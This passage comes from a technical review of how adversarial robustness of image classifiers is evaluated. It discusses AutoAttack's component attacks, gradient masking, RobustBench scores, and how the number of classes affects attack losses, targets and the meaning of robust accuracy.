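Noisy gradients are a third reason why the number of steps does not determine an attack's strength. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, which makes the loss change abruptly between nearly identical images. Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradient over 2,000 slightly different copies of each image, a form of expectation over transformation. They also added steps and kept the best image from each run. Accuracy under attack fell from 67% to 9%, and their checks suggested that a longer attack would lower it further.

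Masking can be unintentional. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites a 2025 finding by Li and others that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some settings of the batch size, the learning rate and the weight it gives to robustness. A researcher could therefore train a model by a trusted method and still get a misleading score.

### AutoAttack and the re-evaluation of 2020

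Since different models defeat different attacks, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack and fixed all the settings in advance:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss runs once for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss runs for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, also runs for 100 steps towards each of nine classes.
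- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image, keeps a change if it makes the model's scores worse, and tries up to 5,000 times.

The attacks run in this order, each only on the images that survived the previous ones. An image that survives them all has gone through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 random trials.

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models (models that always give the same output for the same image) from recent papers. Adversarial accuracy was lower than published for every model except the one by Qin and others. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for 8. They used an adapted version of the attack on nine models with random components, and accuracy was again lower than published for each one.

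Six of the deterministic models show how differently the four attacks can perform. All are CIFAR-10 models except the last.

| Model | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
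| Kim and Wang | 57.23% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Pang and others | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

FAB broke no images on k-Winners-Take-All, where Square did best. Square also gave the lowest or joint-lowest accuracy on all nine MNIST models, although it uses less information about the model than the other three attacks. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable of the four, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on a model, while the cross-entropy version was up to 89 points behind.

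### Scoring each image by its worst attack

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if at least one of its attacks breaks it. The adversarial accuracy it reports is therefore never higher than the lowest single-attack result, and for five of the six models above it is lower. For the model of Wang and Zhang, accuracy averages 48.8% over the four attacks and is 29.10% under the strongest one, but only 26.93% of the images are classified correctly under all four. Adding a weak attack raises the average and makes the defence look better. The average also assumes an attacker who picks one of the attacks at random, which no real attacker would do.

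Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls the per-image method attack bundling and explains why taking the single best attack is not enough. If a test set has two images, and attack 1 fools the model only on the first and attack 2 only on the second, each attack alone gives an error rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both can fool the model every time. With n images and n attacks that each break a different image, the best single attack gives an error rate of 1/n, while the true rate is 100%.

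The method assumes that the attacker can try several attacks before choosing one. Goodfellow notes that an attacker may not be able to if they have little time or if the service would ban them after a few suspicious attempts. If a model has random components, an image that fooled it once may not fool it again, so the evaluator should choose the attack that works best on average over repeated runs.

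### Where AutoAttack's figure is still too high

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed as a minimum test for new defences, also gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench therefore has two accuracy columns, one for the AutoAttack result and one, "best known", for the lowest accuracy from any valid attack.

The two figures are identical for 83 of the 99 CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench list. They differ by less than 0.4 points for twelve others and by more than two points for the remaining four:

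| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | Model it builds on (best known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the leading model | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |

MeanSparse adds an operation to the layers of a trained model. Under AutoAttack, it appeared to make the leading model 1.57 points more robust. When the evaluators used BPDA to get better gradients through the new operation, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original model. The same thing happened with the RaWideResNet and with a CIFAR-100 model, where accuracy with MeanSparse fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the original. Attacks computed on the original model similarly removed the apparent gain of Stable Neural ODE. The apparent improvements probably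 came from making AutoAttack less effective.

The agreement on the other 83 models is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers have tried harder to break some of them than others.

RobustBench also marks some evaluations as potentially unreliable. Pintor and colleagues explain that an evaluation gets this mark when accuracy is lower under Square than under the gradient-based attacks, since an attack with less information should not do better. RobustBench marks Stable Neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All but not MeanSparse, so a model without the mark may still have an inflated score.

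Scionis and colleagues try to measure how close an attack comes to the best available result. They run a large pool of attacks that each look for the smallest successful change, and record the smallest one found for each image. They then build combinations that need less computation than the full pool, repeatedly giving more to whichever attack improves the result most for the amount added. Under a per-pixel limit, these combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 models not used to build them. Under a limit on Euclidean length, they did so on 12 of 13 with 4,000 passes through the model per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. The best result in the pool depends on which attacks it includes, so it does not give the true accuracy either.

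### How much of AutoAttack is necessary

Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the success rate after each part. One of their models was an ordinary robust network, and another used a defence that masks gradients:

| Attacks so far | Success rate, ordinary robust model | Success rate, gradient-masking model | Passes per image, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
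| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 64.3% | 196 |
| + targeted Auto-PGD | 32.2% | 75.6% | 1,440 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 75.6% | 3,290 |
| + Square | 32.2% | 86.5% | 6,683 |

The success rates seem to include images that the models already mislabelled. RobustBench gives the ordinary model an adversarial accuracy of 67.31%, so the model mislabels 32.69% of images under attack, which is close to the 32.2% success rate. Its fool rate would be about 27% if measured only on images it labelled correctly before the attack.

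On this model and two other ordinary ones, the first two attacks found almost everything the full set did, in about a quarter of the running time. On the gradient-masking model, Square added about 11 points. Melis and colleagues conclude that the full set may not be worth the extra running time for models that do not mask gradients. However, an evaluator usually does not know in advance whether a model masks gradients, and running Square is one way to find out.

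Some authors shorten AutoAttack anyway. Because of limited computing resources, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, runs 40 steps instead of 100 and uses a quarter of the test images. Melis and colleagues' results support leaving out FAB. For most practical purposes, running fewer steps can only raise the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged, so the scores can be used to compare models within that paper but not with those on RobustBench.

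### Sanity checks

Three simple checks can expose a faulty attack, although a model can pass them all and still have an inflated score.

Evaluators can increase the number of steps and see whether accuracy keeps falling, but a stable result shows only that more steps of the same attack would not help. An attack whose gradient is zero also gives a stable result. In *MemLoss* (2025), a paper on adversarial training, a CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 52.23% after 40 PGD steps, 52.13% after 200 and 52.10% after both 500 and 1,000. *MemLoss* takes this as a sign that the model does not mask gradients. However, the CIFAR-100 model with 85.21% clean accuracy was just as stable between 500 and 1,000 steps, and AutoAttack still lowered its accuracy by six points.

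A large enough perturbation budget should bring accuracy to zero, because an attacker with no limit could replace the image with a picture of something else. If accuracy stays above zero without a limit, the attack is getting stuck. Pintor and colleagues ran attacks with no perturbation limit on ten images for each of six published defences, five from RobustBench. The attacks failed on all ten images for one defence and on two to five images for each of the others.

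Calling these evaluations unreliable may be too strong. One of the five is the CIFAR-10 model of Carmon and others. RobustBench still lists 59.53% as both that model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well within 8/255.

The remaining check is to run an attack that uses no gradients, such as Square. If it breaks images that the gradient attack could not, the model is probably masking its gradients. This check would have exposed the problem with the model of Pang and others, whose accuracy was 35.82% under Square and 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack. It would have missed the problem with the model of Kim and Wang. That model's accuracy was higher under Square (61.30%) than under the cross-entropy attack (56.64%), as expected without gradient masking, but it was only 34.22% under AutoAttack.

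*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, requires such checks before claiming robustness. PGD with 20 times the normal budget must fool the model, and a gradient-free attack must not reach a higher loss than PGD. PGD must also do better than a random change, and the loss must not fall as the budget grows. All 50 evaluations passed, but each check used only one image, so a problem that affected a minority of images could easily have gone unnoticed.

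### Plain PGD or an ensemble

PGD is short enough to write from scratch and easy to adapt to an unusual defence. It also takes little compute if the evaluator stops attacking each image once it is misclassified or the attack enters a loop. Doldo and colleagues found that 1,000 steps of PGD came within one point of RobustBench's figure on four of their five ImageNet models. They recommend running PGD first and using slower attacks only on the images it fails to fool. AutoAttack already orders its component attacks this way.

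Doldo and colleagues also argue that plain PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD, but one of their figures is hard to reconcile with earlier work. They report that the CIFAR-10 model of Carmon and others has an accuracy of 69.35% under Auto-PGD with five restarts and 500 steps in total. Croce and Hein report 61.74% for the same model with a single run of 100 steps. More computation should not make the attack nearly eight points weaker, so Doldo and colleagues' comparison does not settle which attack is better.

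The argument against relying on PGD alone is that AutoAttack lowers accuracy further, even when PGD runs for many steps. On the four CIFAR-100 models that Doldo and colleagues tested, 1,000 steps of PGD left accuracy between 3.9 and 6.2 points higher than AutoAttack did. On the three CIFAR-10 models, the difference was between 1.5 and 2.9 points. Under PGD, a ResNet-18 had higher accuracy than XCiT-L12, a vision transformer (59.61% against 59.05%), but under AutoAttack it had lower accuracy (56.66% against 57.58%).

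PGD is good enough for tracking a model's progress during training or for a first test of a new model, especially with a logit-based loss or the hybrid of Al-Najjar and Jelasity. A paper that claims a new defence is more robust than existing ones needs at least AutoAttack. If the defence adds an unusual component, the paper also needs an attack designed for that component, because the three MeanSparse models lost their apparent gains only when tested with such an attack.

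## How the number of classes changes the attack

The choice of loss function and target makes almost no difference to a gradient attack when there are only two classes. With a hundred or a thousand classes, it can determine whether the attack finds an adversarial example that exists, and it accounts for much of the computation.

### Two classes

In a two-class model, let m be the margin, the true class's logit minus the other logit. The softmax gives the true class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so the cross-entropy loss depends on the margin alone:

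$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right), \qquad \nabla_x L = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}\, \nabla_x m$$

The fraction is positive for every m, so raising the cross-entropy and lowering the margin move each pixel in the same direction. Since PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, both losses produce the same images from the same start. This is also true of Auto-PGD. It halves its step size when the loss stops rising, and the cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin falls, so the halving happens at the same steps with either loss.

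With two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks coincide because there is only one wrong label to aim for. A targeted attack lowers log(1 + e^m), the loss on the wrong class, where m is the margin. The gradient of that loss is the gradient of m multiplied by 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which is always positive, so the attack lowers the margin, as an untargeted attack does.

The equivalence can fail when rounding distorts the cross-entropy gradient. Croce and Hein write that gradient with a weight of p − 1 on the true class's logit, where p is that class's probability. In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to 1 once the margin passes about 17, so the weight becomes 0 and the attack no longer uses the true logit. Above a margin of about 100, the whole gradient becomes 0. The targeted loss avoids this because its fraction approaches 1 as the margin grows. At a margin of 20, it is almost exactly 1, compared with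 about 0.000000002 for the untargeted loss. On a two-class model with large logits, an evaluator should therefore target the other class or use the margin directly as the loss.

Some two-class networks have a single output s and predict one class if s is positive and the other if s is negative. Treating 0 and s as the two logits leaves every prediction unchanged and lets standard attack code run.

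### How cross-entropy can miss the reachable class

The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability. When the number of classes K is large, many unlikely classes can therefore together outweigh a likely one, even if the attacker can't reach any of the unlikely ones.

A made-up model with one pixel shows this. The attacker can change the pixel by δ, between −1 and 1. One wrong class is near: its logit minus the true logit is −1 − 1.2δ, so it overtakes the true class when δ is below about −0.83. All the other wrong classes are distant, at −4 + δ, and stay below the true class throughout the allowed range. An attack that starts at the original pixel faces these pulls:

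| | K = 10 (8 distant classes) | K = 100 (98 distant classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the near class | 0.243 | 0.116 |
| Combined probability of the distant classes | 0.097 | 0.568 |
| Pull towards negative δ | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Pull towards positive δ | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Where the attack ends | δ = −1, label wrong | δ = 1, label still right |

Both models have the same adversarial example at δ = −1, but the attack misses it when there are 100 classes. The attack's direction flips once there are 25 distant classes. A random start helps at K = 100 only if it falls below about −0.64, which happens less than one time in five. This setup is extreme, because in a real network the gradients from distant classes point in many directions and partly cancel.

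An attack on the margin ignores the distant classes and succeeds in both models. But it follows whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and that class may never overtake the true one. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, give an example with one pixel and three classes. One wrong class scores higher than the other on half of the allowed range but never overtakes the true class, while the other overtakes it on the opposite half. PGD on the margin fails if it starts on the wrong half, so two random starts succeed 75% of the time. Two runs, each aimed at a different wrong class, always succeed.

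The MultiTargeted attack replaces the margin with the difference between one wrong logit and the true logit, and runs once for each wrong class. In a linear model this difference is a linear function of the pixels, so the attack can't get stuck at a lower peak, and K − 1 runs for K classes are certain to find an adversarial example if one exists. The margin takes the maximum of several such functions, so it can have a separate peak for each wrong class.

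Gowal and colleagues tested this on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. With two random starts, PGD on the margin broke 96.16% of the breakable inputs, and MultiTargeted broke all of them. PGD failed only on inputs where just one of the two wrong classes was reachable, and it broke 92.39% of those. Gowal and colleagues regard having few reachable wrong classes as typical of good classifiers.

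The guarantee does not extend to deep networks. However, Gowal and colleagues found that robust CIFAR-10 models are almost linear near each image, and MultiTargeted was clearly the stronger attack on them. The MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues is much less linear. On that model, PGD with 1,800 restarts did slightly better than MultiTargeted with 200 restarts for each of nine targets, reducing accuracy to 88.21% compared with 88.43%.

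### The DLR loss needs three classes, or four

AutoAttack also aims at one class at a time, with a targeted version of the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. The untargeted version uses the third-highest logit and so needs three classes. For a target class t, the loss becomes

$$\text{targeted DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

where the numbers in brackets rank the logits from the highest down. Croce and Hein brought in the fourth logit because the loss could otherwise be constant. Suppose the logits are 2 for cat (the true class), 1 for dog, −1 for ship and −2 for truck, and the target is ship. The numerator is 3. With the untargeted denominator, which is also 3, the loss would be exactly −1. It would stay at −1 however the pixels changed, as long as cat remained first and ship third, so its gradient would be zero. With the fourth logit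 the denominator is 3.5 and the loss is −0.86, which does change with the pixels.

The targeted loss therefore needs at least four classes. With three, an evaluator could use a different denominator, but with two no such loss can work. Shifting and rescaling turns any two unequal logits into 1 and 0, so a loss that ignores both shift and scale has one value for every correct prediction and another for every wrong one. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundary. Under a per-pixel limit, the attack doesn't need such a loss, because the plain margin works at any scale.

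### Running AutoAttack with few classes

The standard AutoAttack suite includes targeted DLR, so it fails on two-class and three-class tasks. The code originally stopped with an index-out-of-bounds error, without warning that there were too few classes. *AutoAttack*, the guide that accompanies Croce and Hein's (2020) code, gives no minimum number of classes. In September 2021 they added automatic checks for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable, and the code now compares the number of classes with the chosen attacks and the number of targets before it starts. With four to nine classes, targeted DLR works, but the evaluator has to lower the number of targets from nine to K − 1.

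The simplest remedy is to drop the DLR attack and keep the other three. Croce and Hein's results give a rough estimate of how much this weakens the evaluation. On the 46 deterministic models in their main comparison, the strongest of the other three attacks was at most 2.6 points behind the full suite. The loss is small because FAB also targets one class at a time and works on the logits. Dropping FAB as well would be much riskier, since the cross-entropy attack would then be the only one that uses gradients. Melis and colleagues found that FAB added nothing on their ten-class models, but they measured this after targeted DLR had already run, so their result does not justify leaving out FAB on a two-class task.

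On a two-class task, replacing DLR with the plain margin only repeats the cross-entropy attack, unless rounding has damaged the gradient or the two runs start from different points. For the same reason, switching losses during a run, as hybrid attacks do, does not help when K is 2. Extra restarts or a targeted cross-entropy attack would be more useful than the margin run.

With three classes, the margin and the cross-entropy do differ. Croce and Hein compared the margin with untargeted DLR on 43 models, nearly all with ten classes. Average accuracy under Auto-PGD was 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, the margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), however, found the margin to be the most reliable single loss on average in tests of ordinary PGD,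 though it sometimes did worse than the cross-entropy. The paper concludes that no loss is reliable enough alone. Someone evaluating a three-class model can run both the margin and the cross-entropy, and can add untargeted DLR through AutoAttack's custom settings.

Whichever option the evaluator chooses, the result is no longer a standard AutoAttack score, and the paper should list the attacks that ran.

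### Nine targets out of 9, 99 or 999

AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which covers every wrong class in a ten-class dataset. When there are many more classes, these attacks never target most of them, although the untargeted cross-entropy attack and Square Attack can still end in any class.

The table gives the number of gradient steps for an image that survives every run. The AutoAttack column counts only targeted Auto-PGD, at 100 steps per target. The last column uses 200 steps and 20 restarts per target, as in Gowal and colleagues' main experiments. With two classes, a plain margin would have to replace DLR.

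| K | Wrong classes | Share covered by nine targets | Steps, at most nine targets | Steps, every wrong class | Steps, MultiTargeted on every wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 9 | 100% | 900 | 900 | 36,000 |
| 100 | 99 | 9.1% | 900 | 9,900 | 396,000 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 0.9% | 900 | 99,900 | 3,996,000 |

On a CIFAR-100 model that still classifies 3,000 images correctly, attacking all 99 wrong classes at 100 steps each would take 27 million more gradient computations than attacking nine. Limiting the attack to nine targets keeps the number of gradient computations from growing with the number of classes. Croce and Hein made targeted attacks standard in August 2020 partly for this reason. The untargeted version of FAB needs a gradient for every class at every step, which they found prohibitive on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

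Implementations of targeted Auto-PGD differ. The version in Torchattacks, a library of attacks, targets every wrong class, but the user has to set the number of classes, which defaults to ten. A user who forgets to change it on CIFAR-100 targets nine classes instead of 99. The default is also 10 steps per target, so a default run on ten classes takes at most 90 steps, a tenth of AutoAttack's 900. A paper that reports "targeted APGD" should therefore give the number of target classes and the number of steps per target.

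### Whether a few targets are enough

Targeting specific classes helps even when the attack covers only a few of them. Croce and Hein compared untargeted DLR, run with five restarts, with a targeted version aimed at nine classes. The targeted attack was stronger on 35 of 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, by as much as 12.48 points, though it also used more steps (900 against 500). On MNIST, the untargeted attack was stronger on six of nine models.

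Gowal and colleagues varied the number of target classes in their MultiTargeted attack while keeping the computation equal. On CIFAR-10, targeting only the top two wrong classes clearly beat PGD on three of four models. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, two targets were enough to beat PGD on all three models they tested. Two of those models were versions of the same network, one with extra layers meant to remove noise. The version with extra layers looked more robust under PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

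Many restarts also seem unnecessary when the targets cover every class. The table below compares MultiTargeted with AutoAttack on two CIFAR-10 models, one of them trained with TRADES. MultiTargeted uses 1,000 steps and 20 restarts for each of nine targets.

| Model | MultiTargeted, up to 180,000 gradient steps | AutoAttack, up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 random trials |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.05% | 44.04% |
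| TRADES | 53.07% | 53.08% |

For larger label sets, the case for a few targets rests partly on where untargeted attacks end. Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, attacked three ordinary networks that sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They recorded how the model had ranked the new label before the attack:

| Attack | Network | New label was the second guess | New label was among the second to fifth guesses |
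|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | AlexNet | 29.9% | 58.2% |
| FGSM | ResNet-18 | 37.9% | 70.4% |
| FGSM | ResNet-50 | 41.1% | 73.9% |
| DeepFool | AlexNet | 73.4% | 97.1% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-18 | 67.1% | 94.7% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-50 | 65.8% | 92.1% |

If the new label were random, it would be one of the model's second to fifth guesses about 1% of the time. For FGSM on ResNet-50, the share of images that move to each guess falls from 41.1% for the second to 6.1% for the fifth, so few images probably move to classes ranked below the tenth.

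This evidence is weaker than it looks, because DeepFool goes to the nearest boundary by design and FGSM follows a gradient that favours likely classes. Both would end near the top of the ranking even if other classes were reachable. The networks were also undefended, and an attack may be able to reach nearly any class on such a model. A robustness figure depends on how many images resist attacks on the first nine targets but could be pushed into another class.

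*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* chooses target classes by assuming that a network is almost linear near each image, instead of ranking them by the model's confidence. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the method ran five times faster than AutoAttack and succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, plus some others. The adversarial accuracy measured with AutoAttack on those datasets is therefore slightly too high for at least some models.

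The wrong class in which the model is most confident can be harder to reach than another wrong class. In a linear approximation, the distance to a class is roughly the gap between its logit and the true class's logit, divided by how fast the attacker can close that gap. Suppose one wrong class is 2 behind the true class and gains at most 10 per unit of budget, while another is 3 behind and gains at most 30. The attacker needs a budget of 0.2 to reach the first, which has the higher logit, but only 0.1 to reach the second.

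### One architecture with 10 and 100 classes

If more classes make a simple attack less effective, the gap between accuracy under a simple attack and accuracy under AutoAttack should grow with the number of classes, K. Doldo and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of PGD on two XCiT-L12 models, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100. The results for the other models in the table are from Croce and Hein, who ran 100 steps of Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. The last column is the gap divided by the accuracy under the simple attack.

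| Model | K | Cross-entropy attack | AutoAttack | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-L12 | 10 | 59.05% | 57.58% | 1.47 | 2.5% |
| XCiT-L12 | 100 | 38.93% | 35.08% | 3.85 | 9.9% |
| Hendrycks and others, WRN-28-10 | 10 | 57.23% | 54.92% | 2.31 | 4.0% |
| Hendrycks and others, WRN-28-10 | 100 | 33.02% | 28.42% | 4.60 | 13.9% |
| Rice and others, WRN-34-20 | 10 | 57.00% | 53.42% | 3.58 | 6.3% |
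| Rice and others, ResNet-18 | 100 | 20.57% | 18.95% | 1.62 | 7.9% |

Of the images that XCiT-L12 still classified correctly under PGD, AutoAttack fooled it on about one in forty on CIFAR-10 and about one in ten on CIFAR-100. The two networks from Hendrycks and others show the same pattern. For the two from Rice and others, which have different architectures, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is smaller in percentage points on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but slightly larger as a share of PGD accuracy.

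These comparisons are consistent with cross-entropy attacks losing strength as the number of classes grows, but they can't establish it. The two versions of XCiT-L12 have the same architecture but different weights. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000, so the CIFAR-100 model may simply have more images close to a boundary, where any better attack would find more failures. AutoAttack also differs from PGD in step size, losses and number of attempts, so targeting may not explain the whole gap. And on CIFAR-100 AutoAttack targets only nine of the 99 wrong classes, so the true gap could be larger.

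ImageNet doesn't fit a simple rule based on class count. It has 1,000 classes, yet PGD was nearly as strong as AutoAttack on most of Doldo and colleagues' ImageNet models. The perturbation budget there is 4/255, half the CIFAR budget, which may make the models closer to linear within the allowed range and the attack easier. A cleaner test would be to train the same architecture twice on the same CIFAR-100 images, once with the 100 class labels and once with the dataset's 20 broader groups as labels, and run the same attacks on both models.

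## How the number of classes changes what a score means

An adversarial accuracy of 50% would be higher than that of every CIFAR-100 model on the RobustBench list, but on a test set with two equally common classes, a program that gives every image the same label also scores 50%.

### A classifier nobody can fool

Suppose a classifier labels every image "cat". If the test set has equally many images of each of K classes, the classifier labels 1/K of them correctly, and no attack can change that. Its adversarial accuracy is 50% with two classes, 10% with ten, 1% with a hundred and 0.1% with a thousand. Its flip rate and correct-only fool rate are always 0% because its prediction never changes.

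The best constant classifier has an accuracy of 1/K only on balanced test sets. On any other set, it predicts the most common class, and its accuracy equals that class's share of the images. The digit 1 makes up about 19.6% of SVHN's test images, so the baseline there is nearly twice 1/K.

Robust training can end up at this baseline. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained networks with provable robustness on ever smaller parts of CIFAR-100, and with very little data the robust accuracy levelled off near chance. They also constructed two-class problems in which one tiny feature of each input reveals the label, while many large features determine it in a complicated way. A classifier that uses the tiny feature has 100% clean accuracy, but an attacker can erase that feature. A classifier that uses the large features can reach 100% robust accuracy.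 But for any size of training set, there is a family of such problems on which every training method averages less than 51% robust accuracy, at most one point better than always predicting the same label.

A model's adversarial accuracy can also fall far below 1/K. Six of the 99 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench have a best known adversarial accuracy under 10%, although their clean accuracy is between 79% and 95%. The constant classifier keeps its score of 1/K under attack because its answers don't depend on the pixels. An ordinary network's answers do, so an attacker can turn nearly all of its correct answers into wrong ones.

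Adversarial accuracy can fall below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, even for a classifier that guesses at random. If the classifier picks a new random label on every run, its accuracy on a single run averages 1/K. But if the evaluator counts an image as broken when any of five runs breaks it, a two-class guesser is correct on all five runs for only one image in 32 on average.

### Adjusting for chance

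One way to take the baseline into account is to rescale adversarial accuracy a so that the constant classifier gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{a - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

| Adversarial accuracy | Adjusted, K = 2 | Adjusted, K = 10 | Adjusted, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −100% | −11.1% | −1.0% |
| 10% | −80% | 0% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 0% | 44.4% | 49.5% |
| 70% | 40% | 66.7% | 69.7% |

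The adjustment changes scores a lot with two classes and very little with a hundred. It never changes how models rank on the same test set, because it applies the same subtraction and division to every score.

The usual argument for such a formula comes from multiple-choice exams and doesn't carry over to attacks. A student who knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest will get s + (1 − s)/K right on average, and solving for s gives the formula above. An attacker, however, will try to change any answer that is correct by luck. A useful model can also have an adjusted score of 0. A two-class model with 99% clean accuracy and 50% adversarial accuracy gets 0, the same as the constant classifier, yet it is far better on images that nobody attacks. Printing the constant classifier's score next to the model's clean and adversarial accuracy is simpler and probably more informative.

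### An attack that flips every prediction

The number of classes also affects what happens to images that the model already mislabels. Suppose a model has 80% clean accuracy and an attack changes its prediction on every image. All the correct predictions become wrong. The other 20% of images move from one wrong label to some other label, which may be the right one. With two classes, it must be the right one. If the new labels are spread evenly over the K − 1 classes that the model did not predict, the results are:

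| K | Wrong predictions that become right | Accuracy after the attack | 100 minus that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 11.1% | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The flip rate and the correct-only fool rate are 100% in every row. At K = 2, the accuracy after the attack equals the model's original error rate, so a worse model gets a higher score. A two-class model with 60% clean accuracy would end at 40%, compared with 20% for the model with 80%. An attack that pushes predictions away from the true label avoids this, because complete success gives 0% accuracy for every K.

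Real flips land on some classes more often than others. The true label is often among the model's top few guesses even when its prediction is wrong, so an attack on that prediction corrects more mistakes than the table assumes. If 30% of the changed wrong labels became right, the model would end at 6% accuracy, whether there were ten classes or a hundred.

The new labels also depend on the attack and on the classes. Mopuri and colleagues found that DeepFool, which moves an image toward the nearest class boundary, nearly always swapped the model's top two guesses. With a universal pattern, which is the same for every image, GoogLeNet's labels for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images came from only 17% of the classes. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the classes of each dataset fall into groups, and that an attack easily changes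 a label to another in the same group.

Some target classes are much harder to reach than others. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes a targeted attack that needs no access to the model under attack. On CIFAR-100, averaged over seven networks, the attack got images classified as "bicycle" 93.6% of the time but as "road" only 40.5% of the time. The paper attributes this difference to networks recognising some classes by colours or other coarse features that a small perturbation cannot easily imitate.

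### Experiments that vary the number of classes

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tested whether having more classes makes a model easier to fool. They trained nine similar small networks on MNIST. The first separated 0s from 1s, and each later one handled one more digit, up to all ten. They chose MNIST because clean accuracy there stays about the same however many digits the network has to separate. They attacked each network with FGSM on test images of its own digits, and accuracy under attack fell as the number of digits rose.

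More digits also mean more training images, so they ran the experiment in two versions. One used every available image, roughly 6,000 per digit. The other used 10,000 images in total, which is 5,000 per digit for two classes and 1,000 per digit for ten. Robustness fell in both, so a shortage of images per class cannot fully explain the drop.

The result is still weak evidence about K in general. Li and colleagues chose a weak attack on purpose, since a strong one might have hidden the differences between networks. The networks were small and had no defence. The digits were added in a single order, from 0 to 9, which made the classes more similar as their number grew. A 0 and a 1 look very different, while similar digits such as 4 and 9 appear together only in the largest set. Li and colleagues also did not adjust for the constant classifier's score, which fell from about 50% to about 10%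 as digits were added.

Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of classes matters when K is fixed. They trained ResNet-50 networks on three datasets, each with 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class. In the first, the classes were photo-editing styles, so the same picture appeared in several classes. In the second, they were ordinary ImageNet categories. In the third, each class consisted of random noise within its own band of brightness. The styles were the easiest to attack and the noise bands the hardest. This order matches the distance between classes relative to the spread within each class.

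In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) had already run a similar test with stronger attacks, including PGD. They added classes in label order on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and counted only images that each network had labelled correctly before the attack. Robustness fell on all three datasets, with some noise. These networks were undefended too, and their training sets grew with K. Sun and colleagues also found that robustness first fell and then rose as they added training data, so the extra images could account for part of the trend.

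In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) tested all their models on the same task, deciding whether a CIFAR-10 image belongs to one chosen class, such as "dog". The models differed only in their training labels. The simplest was trained with the labels "dog" and "other", the next with "dog", "cat" and "other", and so on up to all ten classes. An attack counted as a success only if it moved an image into or out of the chosen class. They trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially, with ten PGD steps and a Euclidean limit of 0.5, and repeated the experiment for 20 random orders of the classes.

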